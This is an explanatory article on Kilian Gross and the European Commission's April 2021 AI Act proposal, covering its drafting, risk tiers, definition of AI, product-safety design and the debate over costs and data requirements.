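# Kilian Gross on the European Commission's April 2021 AI Act proposal

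## Gross's role and the road to the proposal, 2020 to April 2021

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published its draft (the proposal) on 21 April 2021, which became Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 (the adopted Act) after three years of negotiation. Both texts sort uses of AI by risk. They ban a few uses, set requirements for others, mandate disclosure in some cases and leave the rest largely unregulated. Kilian Gross, a German lawyer, headed the Commission unit that wrote the draft. In 2021 and 2022 he was one of the officials who explained it to companies, campaigners and members of the European Parliament.

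### Career and present post

Gross was a lawyer with about twenty years' experience at the Commission when he began working on AI. He started as an in-house lawyer in German industry, mostly on competition law, and joined the Commission in 1999. According to Digital SME, an association of small technology firms, he worked on tax and later on state aid in the Commission's Legal Service. From February 2010 he was deputy and acting head of a unit in the energy department, where he built up a legal team while the unit prepared the EU's Energy Roadmap 2050. In November 2015 he moved to the cabinet, or private office, of Commissioner Günther Oettinger. There he first covered digital subjects such as research, e-commerce and the data economy, and later anti-fraud policy and human resources.

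On 16 January 2020, Gross took over unit A2 in DG CNECT, the Commission department for digital policy. The unit was then called "Technologies and Systems for Digitising Industry". According to *Kilian Gross*, a speaker profile from the American technology think tank ITIF, it was setting up a network of Digital Innovation Hubs and managing EU research projects. It later became the unit for AI policy development and coordination.

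*CV of Kilian Gross*, published by the Mannheim economics institute ZEW, credits the unit with both the White Paper on AI of February 2020 and the proposal. Gross's own share in the White Paper was probably modest, because the Commission published it less than five weeks after he arrived and it drew on the work of the High-Level Expert Group, an outside panel the Commission had appointed in 2018. The evidence for his role in the proposal is much stronger. AIDAQ's *Kilian Gross*, a speaker profile online in June 2026, says he drafted it with his team, followed the negotiations to the end and started putting the law into practice. Such profiles are usually based on what the speaker supplies, but the European Commission's *Daily News* (2025) also gives him "a central role" in the negotiation and rollout of the Act.

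Gross headed the regulation and compliance unit of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the adopted Act, from 16 June 2024, according to IAPP's *Kilian Gross*. RegHorizon's *Kilian Gross* also lists him as the office's deputy director. He has since left AI regulation. On 25 November 2025 the Commission appointed him Director for Enabling and Emerging Technologies in DG CNECT, without setting a start date, and the AIDAQ profile lists him in that post. He now oversees European supercomputing, quantum policy and the Chips Act. He had previously led the legal team for the Chips Act, the EU's law to support semiconductor production. The profile also lists preparing a Quantum Act among his tasks, and the Commission has since proposed that law, according to the European Commission's *Commission proposes Quantum Act and new Sovereign Tech Equity Fund*.

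### How the EU makes a regulation, and what an official can say about it

An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, without national laws to put it into effect. In nearly all cases, only the Commission can propose one. Inside the Commission, a unit such as A2 writes the draft, other departments comment on it, and the commissioners adopt it together. The proposal then goes to the European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, which is made up of national ministers. Each works out its own amendments, and both must adopt the same final wording. They usually agree on it in closed three-way talks with the Commission, which defends its text and helps to broker compromises.

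A head of unit ranks below a director, a director-general and the commissioner. EU staff rules protect officials' freedom of expression but also require loyalty to the institution. In practice, a head of unit who speaks at a conference or before a committee presents and defends the Commission's position. Even if Gross thought a clause of the proposal was mistaken, he was unlikely to say so on a public panel. His talks are therefore good evidence of how the Commission justified its text, but weak evidence of his private views. He had even less freedom to speak before April 2021, because the commissioners had not yet adopted a draft and hinting at one would have pre-empted their decision.

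### The White Paper of February 2020

The European Commission publishes White Papers to set out policy options and invite comment before it legislates. Its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) combined investment plans with the outline of a law, which it left open for debate.

The argument for a new law started with gaps in the EU's product-safety rules. These rules cover products but, in principle, not services, so they missed AI-based services in health, finance or transport. Outside a few sectors, it was unclear whether they covered software sold on its own. They also focused on risks present when a product goes on sale, while an AI system can change afterwards through updates or further learning. Several member states were meanwhile considering their own AI laws, and the Commission feared that companies would face different rules in each country.

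Its answer was to split AI applications into high-risk ones, which would face binding requirements, and all others, which would not. An application would count as high-risk if it met two conditions together:

- The sector is one where significant risks are to be expected. The law would list these sectors exhaustively. The Commission's examples were healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector, such as border control, the courts and social security.
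- The particular use is also likely to create significant risks, for instance of injury or death, or of legal effects on someone's rights.

The second condition was meant to exclude harmless uses. For example, a fault in a hospital's appointment-scheduling system would not normally justify legislation, even though healthcare may be a risky sector.

The Commission required both conditions to keep the scope narrow, partly to spare small companies. But this test poorly suited some of the most sensitive uses. Every sector hires people, so no list of sectors can single out recruitment software. The Commission therefore made exceptions, under which AI used for recruitment or in situations affecting workers' rights would always be high-risk, as would remote biometric identification and other intrusive surveillance. With hiring and facial recognition covered by exceptions, the sector condition mattered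 less than its place in the text suggested. The April 2021 proposal replaced the two-part test with four tiers of risk.

High-risk systems would have to meet requirements on training data, record-keeping, information for the organisations using them, robustness and accuracy, and human oversight. Before reaching the market, they would also need a conformity assessment to check that they meet those requirements. Other AI would stay under existing law, but its makers could apply for a voluntary quality label, whose conditions they would then have to meet.

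The Commission distinguished the developer of a system from its deployer and argued that each of these duties should fall on whichever of them could best deal with the risk. A developer can control how it trains a system but has much less control over how others use it. In the proposal, the developer became the "provider" and the deployer became the "user". The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The user is the organisation or professional operating it. If a software firm sells a program that ranks job applications, the firm is the provider and the employer who runs the program is the user. The applicant is neither, although in everyday English "user" suggests a member of the public. The adopted Act went back to "deployer".

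The White Paper left open whether remote biometric identification should ever be allowed in public places. This technology recognises people at a distance by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. The Commission distinguished it from authentication, in which a system compares a face with a single stored template, as at an automated border gate. EU data-protection law already prohibited, in principle, the processing of biometric data to identify individuals, with exceptions chiefly for substantial public interest or, in police work, strict necessity. By classing remote identification as high-risk, the Commission implied that it could be lawful under conditions. But it also kept a complete ban possible by announcing a European debate on "the specific circumstances, if any, which might justify such use" in public places.

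### What the consultation found

The public consultation opened with the White Paper on 19 February 2020. The Commission had set a deadline of 19 May, but the results page for its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gives 14 June as the closing date. The consultation drew 1,215 responses. Eline Chivot's *Event Recap* describes how Irina Orssich, who led an AI team in DG CNECT, presented the preliminary results to a panel at the Center for Data Innovation, an ITIF think tank.

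The survey first asked people how important they found a list of concerns about AI. It then asked whether existing EU legislation could address those concerns and, if not, whether AI needed specific new rules. The best-known result is that only 3 percent of respondents thought current legislation was sufficient. According to Science|Business, a news service on research policy, 42 percent backed a new regulatory framework and 33 percent thought changes to existing legislation would be enough. The remaining 22 percent gave none of these three answers.

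The 3 percent is strong evidence that respondents saw gaps in the law, but much weaker evidence that they wanted an AI Act. The largest group, though less than half of respondents, wanted a new framework, while a third would have been content with amendments to existing laws. Respondents chose to take part, so these percentages don't measure opinion among Europeans at large.

Support was also lukewarm for the White Paper's central idea, that compulsory requirements should apply only to high-risk AI. According to Chivot, 43 percent agreed with it. Science|Business reported that the share was 54.6 percent among respondents from industry and business, for whom a narrower law would cost less. Checks before a system reaches the market were far more popular, with 85 percent in favour. The Commission kept both features in the proposal, although on these figures only the checks had broad support.

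### September 2020: "We will not exclude any option"

On 3 September 2020, Gross took these results to the European Parliament's Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection. The European Parliament's *Minutes* (2020) list him under an agenda item on the Commission's plans for digital strategy, AI and data, and include Marcel Kolaja, a Czech member from the Pirate Party, among the speakers. That same morning, the committee adopted, by 40 votes to 4, an opinion Kolaja had steered on the use of AI by police and courts.

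The minutes do not record what anyone said, so this account comes from Biometric Update's *European Commission hasn’t completely ruled out biometric facial recognition ban*, a trade-press article that relies on the news site Euractiv. Kolaja asked about a ban on facial recognition in public spaces. "We will not exclude any option," Gross replied, and he promised a careful analysis of existing legislation. He said Europe already had "strong legislation on facial recognition that should not be overlooked", meaning the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The Commission would look at whether it needed to add safeguards or go further and disallow the technology in certain cases, in certain areas or for a limited time.

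He also told the committee that respondents to the consultation saw discrimination and threats to fundamental rights as the biggest risks, and that many were worried about remote biometric identification in public spaces. By his figures, 28 percent wanted it banned there.

The article fairly describes the Commission as "still considering" a ban, but Gross did not say that a ban was likely or that he favoured one. His answer closely follows the White Paper's "if any", and his reminder about the GDPR suggests, if anything, that existing law already addressed much of the problem. According to Biometric Update, the Commission had been considering a five-year ban in January 2020 but soon changed its mind. That recent reversal gave Gross good reason not to commit the Commission to another position. Still, his answer shows that less than eight months before the proposal, the Commission was publicly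 treating partial and temporary bans as real options.

The Commission's overall aim changed less than its means of achieving it. In the impact assessment that accompanied the proposal, the Commission repeated the White Paper's call for an "ecosystem of trust". It said firm requirements would give citizens the confidence to take up AI and encourage businesses to develop it. Gross would defend both promises for the next two years, to audiences that mostly cared about one of them.

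### The surviving record for 2021 and 2022

There is little documentation of how he did so. His best-documented public talk is a panel on 5 May 2021, two weeks after the proposal appeared. It is the only event on his ITIF speaker page, and the host, ITIF's Center for Data Innovation, also wrote the report of it. The Center was not neutral. In her account of the 2020 panel, Chivot had warned that a burdensome framework would keep European start-ups from growing. The Center's report of the 2021 panel could be accurate and still focus on the exchanges that interested the Center.

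Parliamentary committee records offer firmer evidence that Gross appeared, but official minutes such as those from September 2020 record only the date and the speakers, not what they said. There are also some slides, which present the Commission's case in its own terms but don't show what he added aloud or how he answered questions. Speakers at the September 2021 meetings are hard to identify because an official report lists them by post, not by name.

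The record of what Gross said in 2022 is sparse. The ZEW CV mentions the proposal for a Chips Act, which the Commission made in February 2022, so someone wrote or updated it after that date, presumably for an event, but it doesn't record anything he said. The two talks on his IAPP page, both at data-protection congresses, date from 2024 and 2025, when he was explaining a finished law. He very probably spoke in public more often in 2022 than the record shows, since Parliament and the Council were then working through his unit's text. But no recording or detailed report of a named talk from that year has been found, and the Commission's answers from those months come mainly from its documents and from other officials.

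## The April 2021 design: definition, risk tiers and product-safety rules

No slides by Gross from 2021 have surfaced, but his colleagues in DG CNECT used a shared set of slides to explain the proposal. The earliest deck is *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which Lucilla Sioli, the director above Gross, presented at a webinar two days after the proposal was published. On 29 April Gabriele Mazzini (2021), another official in the department, reused the deck's title and several of its slides, and Irina Orssich (2021) showed much the same material on 8 June. The fullest chart of the enforcement system is in the European Commission's *A European approach to Artificial Intelligence*, an undated deck on file with the Brazilian Senate that names no presenter. Because whole slides recur across the decks, they show the Commission's agreed explanation.

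### What counted as AI

The European Commission defined an "AI system" as software that meets two conditions. First, its developer used at least one technique listed in Annex I, which covered machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and statistical approaches. Second, the software can produce outputs that influence its surroundings, such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, in pursuit of objectives set by humans.

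A CV-screening tool trained on past hiring decisions easily meets both parts of the definition, because it uses machine learning and recommends candidates for a purpose that people chose. A customer-service chatbot built on a language model and a spam filter trained on emails that people have labelled as junk also meet both parts.

Sioli said that the definition should be as neutral as possible, to cover techniques that nobody had yet developed, and that the list of techniques in Annex I should provide legal certainty. These aims conflict, because a closed list can't include techniques that don't exist yet. To address this, the Commission proposed that it could update the list without a new law. But it could add only techniques with characteristics similar to those already listed, so a truly novel one might have been excluded.

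Stakeholders had mostly asked for a narrow and precise definition, but Annex I was broad. Read literally, "statistical approaches" include the trend line that a shop owner fits to last year's sales in a spreadsheet. Hildebrandt (2021), in *The proposal for an EU AI Act of 21 April 2021*, read the breadth as intentional, with the narrowing left to the rules on high-risk systems. Under those rules, the shop owner's forecast would trigger no duties, but every requirement would apply to an employer who scores applicants with an equally simple formula, because recruitment is a high-risk use.

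Commission officials later described the definition more narrowly than they had written it. At a meeting on 29 September 2021, they told staff of the EU's ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, that humans give an AI system its objectives but not explicitly the rules for reaching them, whereas the outputs of traditional software follow directly from rules that people have written, according to the meeting report (European Ombudsman, 2021). Article 3 of the proposal did not make this distinction.

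Others objected to using a list at all. Boucher and Pierer (2021), in *STOA meets its International Advisory Board to discuss the Artificial Intelligence Act*, describe a meeting on 24 June 2021 between members of the European Parliament's science and technology panel, STOA, and its outside advisers. Several participants warned that lists of techniques and of high-risk uses would quickly become outdated and leave the institutions constantly catching up, and some suggested general criteria instead. Italy said in comments circulated by the Council of the EU that a definition limited to software might miss AI built purely in hardware.

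Parliament and the Council dropped the list. Under the adopted Act, an AI system is a "machine-based system" that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs. "Machine-based" covers hardware too, which addresses Italy's concern. The system's objectives may be implicit, and it need not keep learning after release. A recital, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, still names machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, but not statistical ones. It also excludes systems that only execute rules written by people, much as the officials had suggested in September 2021. A program that rejects every applicant without a driving licence is therefore not AI under the Act.

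The critics of lists thus got a general criterion, but legal certainty now depends on the meaning of "infers". The European Commission tried to clarify the word in its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), approved in February 2025 and formally adopted in July. The guidelines exclude basic data processing, such as filtering a customer database, and simple predictions, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. They also exclude a classic chess program that evaluates positions by fixed rules, but they count early medical expert systems, which reason from knowledge that doctors supplied, as AI.

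The treatment of regression is harder to follow. Logistic regression is a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from past data. The Commission places such established methods outside the definition because they don't go beyond "basic data processing", even though it accepts that they can infer. Yet its example of a system the definition covers is a spam filter trained on labelled emails, which developers can build with logistic regression. They can also use logistic regression to build a CV-screening tool, which could reproduce the bias in past hiring decisions as much as a more complex model could. The passage mainly concerns software that speeds up mathematical optimisation, so a court might read the exclusion narrowly.

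The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, criticised the February version in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ebers (2024) lists an "overly broad AI definition" among the Act's faults. CCIA, a technology industry association, supported that research. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

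### Four tiers of risk

The officials' slides sort AI into four tiers: unacceptable risk, high risk, transparency risk, and minimal or no risk. In the first, the Commission proposed to ban four practices:

- subliminal techniques that distort a person's behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm;
- exploiting the vulnerabilities of a group, due to age or disability, with the same likely result;
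- social scoring by or for public authorities, where the score leads to disproportionate treatment or to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated part of life;
- "real-time" remote biometric identification by law enforcement in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions.

Sioli illustrated the first ban with an inaudible sound that makes truck drivers stay on the road longer than is safe, and the second with a talking doll that coaxes a child into dangerous challenges. Such extreme examples fit the bans' narrow wording, which did not cover manipulation that only costs people money. The Commission left that to existing law, such as consumer and data-protection rules. Her example of the fourth ban was a live search of passing faces for a terrorist. This was an odd choice, because that ban had exceptions for preventing terrorist attacks, finding suspects of serious crimes and searching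 for victims.

A 2026 amendment extended the list of bans to AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. The new bans apply from 2 December 2026.

AI could qualify as high-risk in two ways. The first applied to AI that was a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex II, such as those on machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices, or a safety component of one. The product law also had to require an outside body to assess the product before sale. Cars and aircraft fall under separate laws, so the Commission planned to take the AI requirements into account when it next wrote detailed rules under those laws.

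The second route was Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in eight areas:

- biometric identification and categorisation
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services and benefits
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Only specified uses within each area counted as high-risk. Software that helps a judge interpret the law was high-risk, but software that removes names from judgments was not. The CV-screening tool was high-risk because recruitment was a specified use. The Commission included recruitment software because it can affect people's careers and livelihoods and may perpetuate discrimination, for example against women or disabled people. The Commission could add further uses to Annex III if they posed an equal or greater risk, but only within the eight areas. Adding a ninth area would require a new law, so updates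 could only partly address the STOA advisers' worry about outdated lists.

The transparency tier carried three duties. People must be told when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. They must also be told when a system is detecting their emotions or using biometric data to sort them into categories. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake, a realistic but false image, recording or video, must label it, with exceptions for purposes such as law enforcement and free expression. The customer-service chatbot belongs in this tier, and its provider's only new duty is to make sure customers know they are talking to a machine. The spam filter belongs in the last tier, for which the Commission proposed voluntary codes of conduct but no new obligations. Existing law, including data protection law, still applied to both.

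The slides show these tiers as a pyramid-like sequence but describe them as "not mutually exclusive". Each tier is a set of duties with its own trigger, and one system can trigger several. A chatbot that interviews job applicants would have to meet the high-risk requirements and disclose that it is a machine. The undated deck places biometric systems in all four tiers. Every remote identification system is high-risk as a product, while using one live for policing in a public place is banned outside the exceptions. A firm could therefore lawfully sell the police a system that they may use only in certain circumstances. Emotion recognition triggers disclosure, and unlocking something by matching a face to its owner carries minimal risk.

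High-risk duties depend on a system's intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The Commission took this approach from product-safety law. It makes sense for software because the same text classifier could sort emails or job applicants, with very different consequences for the people concerned. But it also gives providers a lot of control over how their systems are classified. A firm that markets a general document-ranking tool without mentioning recruitment could stay out of the high-risk tier even if some customers rank CVs with it. The Commission partly addressed this by treating a change of intended purpose as a substantial modification. According to Sioli's slides, such a change requires a new conformity assessment even when a third party makes it.

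Use-based tiers can also miss harms that build up slowly. Some participants in the STOA meeting gave the example of targeted content, where each recommendation may be harmless but millions together could have serious effects. Others noted that discriminatory AI also causes harm outside the eight areas.

### A product-safety law for software

Gross's *The EU AI Act and cybersecurity*, a slide deck whose contents date it to 2025, summarises the adopted Act as "Horizontal product safety legislation" and describes its rules as "classic" internal-market law. "Horizontal" means that the rules apply across all sectors. The phrasing may not be his own, because Laura Jugel, a legal officer in the AI Office, has an almost identical deck with the same title. Still, it is the closest thing to a description of the model under his name, and it matches the undated deck, which lists "Product Safety approach"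 among the proposal's foundations.

The proposal is modelled on the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common system for regulating products such as toys and machinery. Legislators set general requirements, standards bodies work out the technical detail, and manufacturers show that their products comply before selling them. National authorities then check products on the market.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the proposal gives consistency as the main reason for reusing this system. AI was already going into machines and medical devices that had to pass these checks, so assessing the AI at the same time would avoid duplicate procedures. The framework also suited the proposal's main legal basis, the EU's power to harmonise rules for the single market, because a compliant product can move freely between member states. General requirements would let providers choose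 their own technical solutions as the field changed, and member states could rely on existing authorities. These are good reasons for AI in a lift but weaker ones for recruitment software, where the main danger is unfair treatment and there was no existing product check.

The provider of the CV-screening tool would first have to meet the requirements. It must run a risk-management process throughout the system's life, covering both the intended use and foreseeable misuse, such as an employer rejecting everyone below the top ten without reading their applications. The training and test data must be relevant, representative, and "free of errors and complete", a phrase that soon drew objections. The provider must examine the data for bias, and may process sensitive information such as ethnicity where strictly necessary to detect or correct bias.

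The provider must also write technical documentation and build in automatic logging. The instructions for the employer must explain how accurate the tool is and how it performs for the groups of people it will assess. The tool must be designed so that a recruiter can understand its limits, watch for the tendency to trust it too much, and overrule or stop it. It must also be accurate enough for its purpose and resist errors and cyberattacks.

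Requirements such as an "appropriate level of accuracy" are too vague for an engineer to build to, so harmonised standards were supposed to supply the detail. A provider that follows a standard is presumed to meet the matching requirement, though it can choose another method and prove compliance itself. If standards were missing or inadequate, the Commission could issue its own specifications. In September 2021 its officials expected standards to be ready by the time the law applied. Gross's slides still listed them as "in preparation" in 2025, and Danish Standards' *Digital omnibus for AI approved* gives the wait for standards and guidance as one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules.

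The provider of the CV-screening tool would then carry out the conformity assessment through internal checks, as would providers of nearly all Annex III systems. Remote biometric identification was the exception and needed an outside assessor, called a notified body. For AI in regulated products, the outside bodies that already assessed the product would also check the AI. The Commission argued that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to develop and that professional certifiers had more experience with product safety than with other kinds of risk. That supports a gradual start, but the Commission was also in effect admitting that the product-safety system was least prepared for the uses that most directly threatened people's rights.

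If the tool passes, the provider signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking familiar from toys and appliances, and registers the tool in a public EU database. The provider can then sell the tool throughout the EU. The employer, as the user, must follow the instructions, ensure human oversight, monitor the tool and report serious incidents to the provider.

The provider's duties would continue after the sale. It would have to collect data on how the tool performs and tell the authorities about any serious incident, or any malfunction that breaches fundamental-rights obligations. The malfunction category matters more here, since the proposal defined a "serious incident" by death, damage to health, property or the environment, or disruption of critical infrastructure, which does not cover unfair rejection. Market surveillance authorities could investigate the tool and have it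 corrected or withdrawn. An equality body could request its documentation and ask for technical testing. If the provider later changed the tool in a way that affected compliance, it would have to repeat the assessment, unless the change came from continued learning and the provider had planned and assessed it from the start.

The rules would also have applied to the Commission. Its officials told the ombudsman's staff that they were researching AI to match applicants' CVs with job descriptions, and that they were aware of the risk of bias. If the Commission had provided or used such a tool, the European Data Protection Supervisor, the data protection authority for EU institutions, would have supervised it.

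### The gap: general-purpose AI

Rules based on intended purpose work poorly for a large language model, which can draft letters, write code or rank CVs, because its developer may intend no particular use, and so no high-risk one. If a start-up built a CV-screening tool on another company's model, the proposal treated the start-up as the provider and made it responsible for the quality of the training data, although only the model's developer knew what most of those data were. The Commission anticipated this problem in a recital that asked suppliers of "pre-trained models" to cooperate "as appropriate" with providers, but this gave the start-up a weak basis for demanding information from a much larger company.

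At the June 2021 STOA meeting, participants suggested that the Commission's focus on specific applications might be missing an opportunity to address general-purpose AI, which could become increasingly important. Boucher and Pierer do not name them. The suggestion came about seventeen months before the release of ChatGPT made the point obvious, and early enough to influence the negotiations.

Parliament and the Council added a separate chapter on general-purpose models. Gross's slides summarise it as transparency for all such models and risk management for those with "systemic risk", meaning models powerful enough to cause harm on a large scale. They also describe the Act as "No regulation of technology, but of use cases". That is a fair summary of the 2021 proposal but not of the whole law, because the new duties apply to a model whatever its use.

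Ebers considers the chapter inconsistent with a truly risk-based approach. He has a point if risk depends only on how a system is used. But some risks come from what a model can do in almost any application, and often only its developer can test for or reduce them. The White Paper had argued that each duty should fall on whoever can best deal with the risk, and on that principle the chapter corrects the proposal more than it contradicts it.

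Enforcement is also divided between national market surveillance authorities, which mainly supervise AI systems, and the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. The model rules have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can evaluate models, restrict their availability in the EU and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 2026 amendment also expanded the AI Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Commission can therefore already enforce the rules for the language model underneath a CV-screening tool, but the high-risk requirements for the tool itself apply only from 2 December 2027.

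## May 2021: the case to industry and members of Parliament

Gross defended the proposal on 5 May 2021 in an hour-long webinar at the Center for Data Innovation. In *What's Next on the EU's Proposed AI Law?*, Mueller (2021) lists four other panellists: Cornelia Kutterer of Microsoft, Annika Linck of Digital SME, and two German members of the European Parliament, the Christian Democrat Axel Voss and the liberal Svenja Hahn.

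Benjamin Mueller, an analyst at the Center, moderated the panel and wrote the recap. He quoted Gross only once and paraphrased the rest. Less than three months later he published a report attacking the cost of the Act, so he had no reason to make Gross's case look stronger than it was. Gross may have replied to critics even where the recap contains no reply.

Gross began by reassuring his audience that the Commission saw huge potential in AI, wanted to encourage its development in Europe, and believed that "about 80 to 85 percent of AI does not need significant regulation." The rest needed a law, he said, because AI systems can be opaque, hard to predict, hard to explain and dependent on large amounts of data. For example, rejecting a woman for a job because of her sex is illegal with or without software, but if an employer's CV-screening tool ranks her low and nobody can tell why, she will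 struggle to prove discrimination. Gross wanted people to keep their legal remedies and have the same protection as in the analogue world. He added that one set of rules for all sectors would prevent a patchwork of national or industry-specific ones.

Mueller later told the technology news site Tech Monitor that EU law already outlawed discrimination and protected workers, and that legislators should wait for evidence that those laws were failing. The opacity of AI systems is a good answer to this, because it can hide such failures. But opacity doesn't explain the Commission's choice of high-risk systems, which included a transparent formula for scoring applicants but not an opaque system for recommending films.

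### How much AI would face significant rules

Taken literally, Gross's figure means that 15 to 20 percent of AI needs significant regulation. The Commission's impact assessment put the high-risk share slightly lower, at 5 to 15 percent of applications. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) gives 10 percent, which the Brussels think tank and its partners had assumed in a study supporting that assessment. Gross may have been rounding cautiously, or including banned uses and some uses with only transparency duties.

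None of these figures came from counting AI systems. The Commission reasoned that high-risk uses were meant to be exceptional and so should make up no more than 5 to 15 percent. The support study's 10 percent was a share of investment, not of applications, and the study states that "the actual proportion is unknown" (quoted in Voss 2022, *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*).

appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) tried to check the estimate against examples. appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes AI in industry, took 106 AI systems from public sources and classified them under the draft rules. It found 18 percent high-risk, 42 percent low-risk and 40 percent unclear, with one system possibly banned. The high-risk share could therefore have been anywhere from 18 to 58 percent. The lower end fits Gross's claim, and appliedAI gathered from talks with EU institutions that most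 of the unclear cases could turn out to be low-risk. But it expected companies in doubt to assume the opposite, to be safe.

The result also depends heavily on the choice of examples. appliedAI took 8 to 14 systems from each of ten business functions, regardless of their market share. Nine of the ten systems in human resources were high-risk, compared with none of the 14 in marketing and sales. The study also predates a filter in Article 6(3) of the adopted Act, as the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* notes. Under that filter, a system for a listed use can be exempt from the high-risk tier if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task.

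A larger study from 2026, the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, covered 628 German AI start-ups. Of the 559 it could classify, 25.4 percent were high-risk, 26.3 percent had transparency duties and 48.3 percent were low-risk. The institute concluded that the Commission's estimate did not apply to German start-ups. However, it counted each company by its riskiest use, while the Commission had estimated a share of all uses. The start-ups had 2,451 uses in total. If each of the 142 high-risk companies had only one high-risk use, those uses would make up about 6 percent of the total, near the bottom of the Commission's range. The true share is probably higher, because a company with one high-risk use, such as a recruitment tool, may well have others.

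Gross's figure was therefore a reasonable guess about uses of AI, but it could mislead a founder about her own company. According to the 2026 figures, a German AI start-up has about a one-in-four chance of facing the high-risk rules.

### Rights or the single market

According to the recap, Gross also said that the law aimed at a general approach to trustworthy and ethical AI and was not a single-market issue as such. This is in tension with his own argument about fragmentation and with the proposal's main legal basis, the single-market power in Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The EU has no general power to legislate on ethics or fundamental rights, so if the law had had nothing to do with the single market, the Court of Justice could have annulled most of it.

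But a law can serve both aims. In its 2000 ruling on tobacco advertising, the Court held that a law under this power must genuinely remove obstacles to trade or prevent likely ones. Once it does, legislators may give decisive weight to another aim, such as public health. So fragmentation could justify the EU's power to act, while the protection of rights determined much of what the rules required. Gross's reported remark makes sense as a description of the law's purpose, though not of its legal basis, and the awkward phrasing may be Mueller's. The evidence of fragmentation was weaker, because in 2020 the Commission had pointed mainly to national laws that governments were still considering. The proposal was therefore mostly preventive.

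The Commission also wanted to shield lower-risk AI, the 80 to 85 percent of the market that would face "no significant regulation", from diverging national rules. If a member state decided that one of these uses was dangerous, EU law might stop its parliament from imposing its own requirements.

Voss immediately used Gross's remark to argue that Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee should lead on the law if it was not really about the single market. He added that the Internal Market Committee was busy with other digital laws. Parliament instead gave the lead jointly to its internal market and civil liberties committees. Voss thought the EU could adopt the Act within 12 months at best, but adoption took three years.

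### "Free of errors and complete"

Kutterer welcomed the focus on high-risk uses and the division of duties between developers and deployers. She objected mainly to the requirement that training and test data be "free of errors and complete". She doubted that any dataset could meet this standard, or that meeting it would prevent bias. Even if a company's hiring records were accurate and included every applicant for twenty years, a tool trained on them would still learn any prejudice the recruiters had.

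She also pointed out that accuracy and fairness can conflict. If developers measure a CV-screening tool by how well it predicts past decisions, correcting for past discrimination will make it look less accurate. The proposal required both accuracy and checks for bias without explaining how to choose between them.

The recap contains no reply from Gross. A recital in the draft partly answered the objection, saying that the data should be sufficiently free of errors and complete "in view of the intended purpose of the system". But recitals only help to interpret a law, and the binding article was absolute. Microsoft, which would have had to comply, had an interest in looser wording. Microsoft's *A Balancing Act* (September 2021) backed the Act's "vision and direction" but warned against overly prescriptive rules.

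Kutterer was right on this point, and the legislators changed the text. In June 2023 Parliament proposed data "appropriately vetted for errors", according to Baker Botts' *Preparing for the EU AI Act*. The adopted Act requires data to be free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible", a phrase repeated in its *Recital 67*. Developers can meet that standard, but it will make breaches harder for authorities to prove.

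Her point about bias concerned more than the wording. Providers had limited permission to use sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, to check for bias, and a 2026 amendment extended that permission to organisations using high-risk systems and to other AI systems and models.

### Small firms and the cost of compliance

Hahn and Linck spoke for small firms. Hahn said European companies were "not exactly at the forefront of the digital industry" and should not fall further behind. She wanted to loosen some provisions and strengthen the proposal's regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under an authority's supervision. Linck said the GDPR had been a costly nightmare for small businesses and had increased market concentration. She asked for targeted relief and a narrower law. She also cited evidence that small firms' main barriers to adopting AI were shortages of capital,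 skills and data. Regulation is not on that list, but complying with it takes money and skilled staff.

Gross replied that the law would help business by streamlining the requirements for developers and clarifying the liability of those who deploy AI. He said it would also give small firms a competitive advantage, because they could present their tools as certified by the EU as trustworthy. He acknowledged that the Commission didn't want to suggest that AI was too risky to pursue.

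The point about streamlined requirements is his strongest. A large company can pay lawyers to deal with 27 sets of national rules, whereas a small one might stay out of most countries. The claim about liability is weaker, because the proposal divided duties between providers and users but didn't settle who must compensate a person harmed by an AI system. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022 and withdrew it in 2025, although a revised Product Liability Directive now covers software.

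The trust label is also weaker than it sounds. Nearly all providers of listed systems check their own work, so the EU certifies nothing, and every lawful competitor must carry the same CE marking. The label might still help an unknown start-up compete with a famous brand that customers already trust. Mueller told Tech Monitor there was no evidence that a lack of trust was holding back European AI start-ups.

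Estimates of the cost to weigh against these benefits differed widely. The Commission put the cost of meeting the requirements at €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system that took €170,000 to develop. In July 2021 Mueller, in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, put the total cost to the economy at €31 billion. He said a small firm with one high-risk system could pay up to €400,000, or about 40 percent of its profits.

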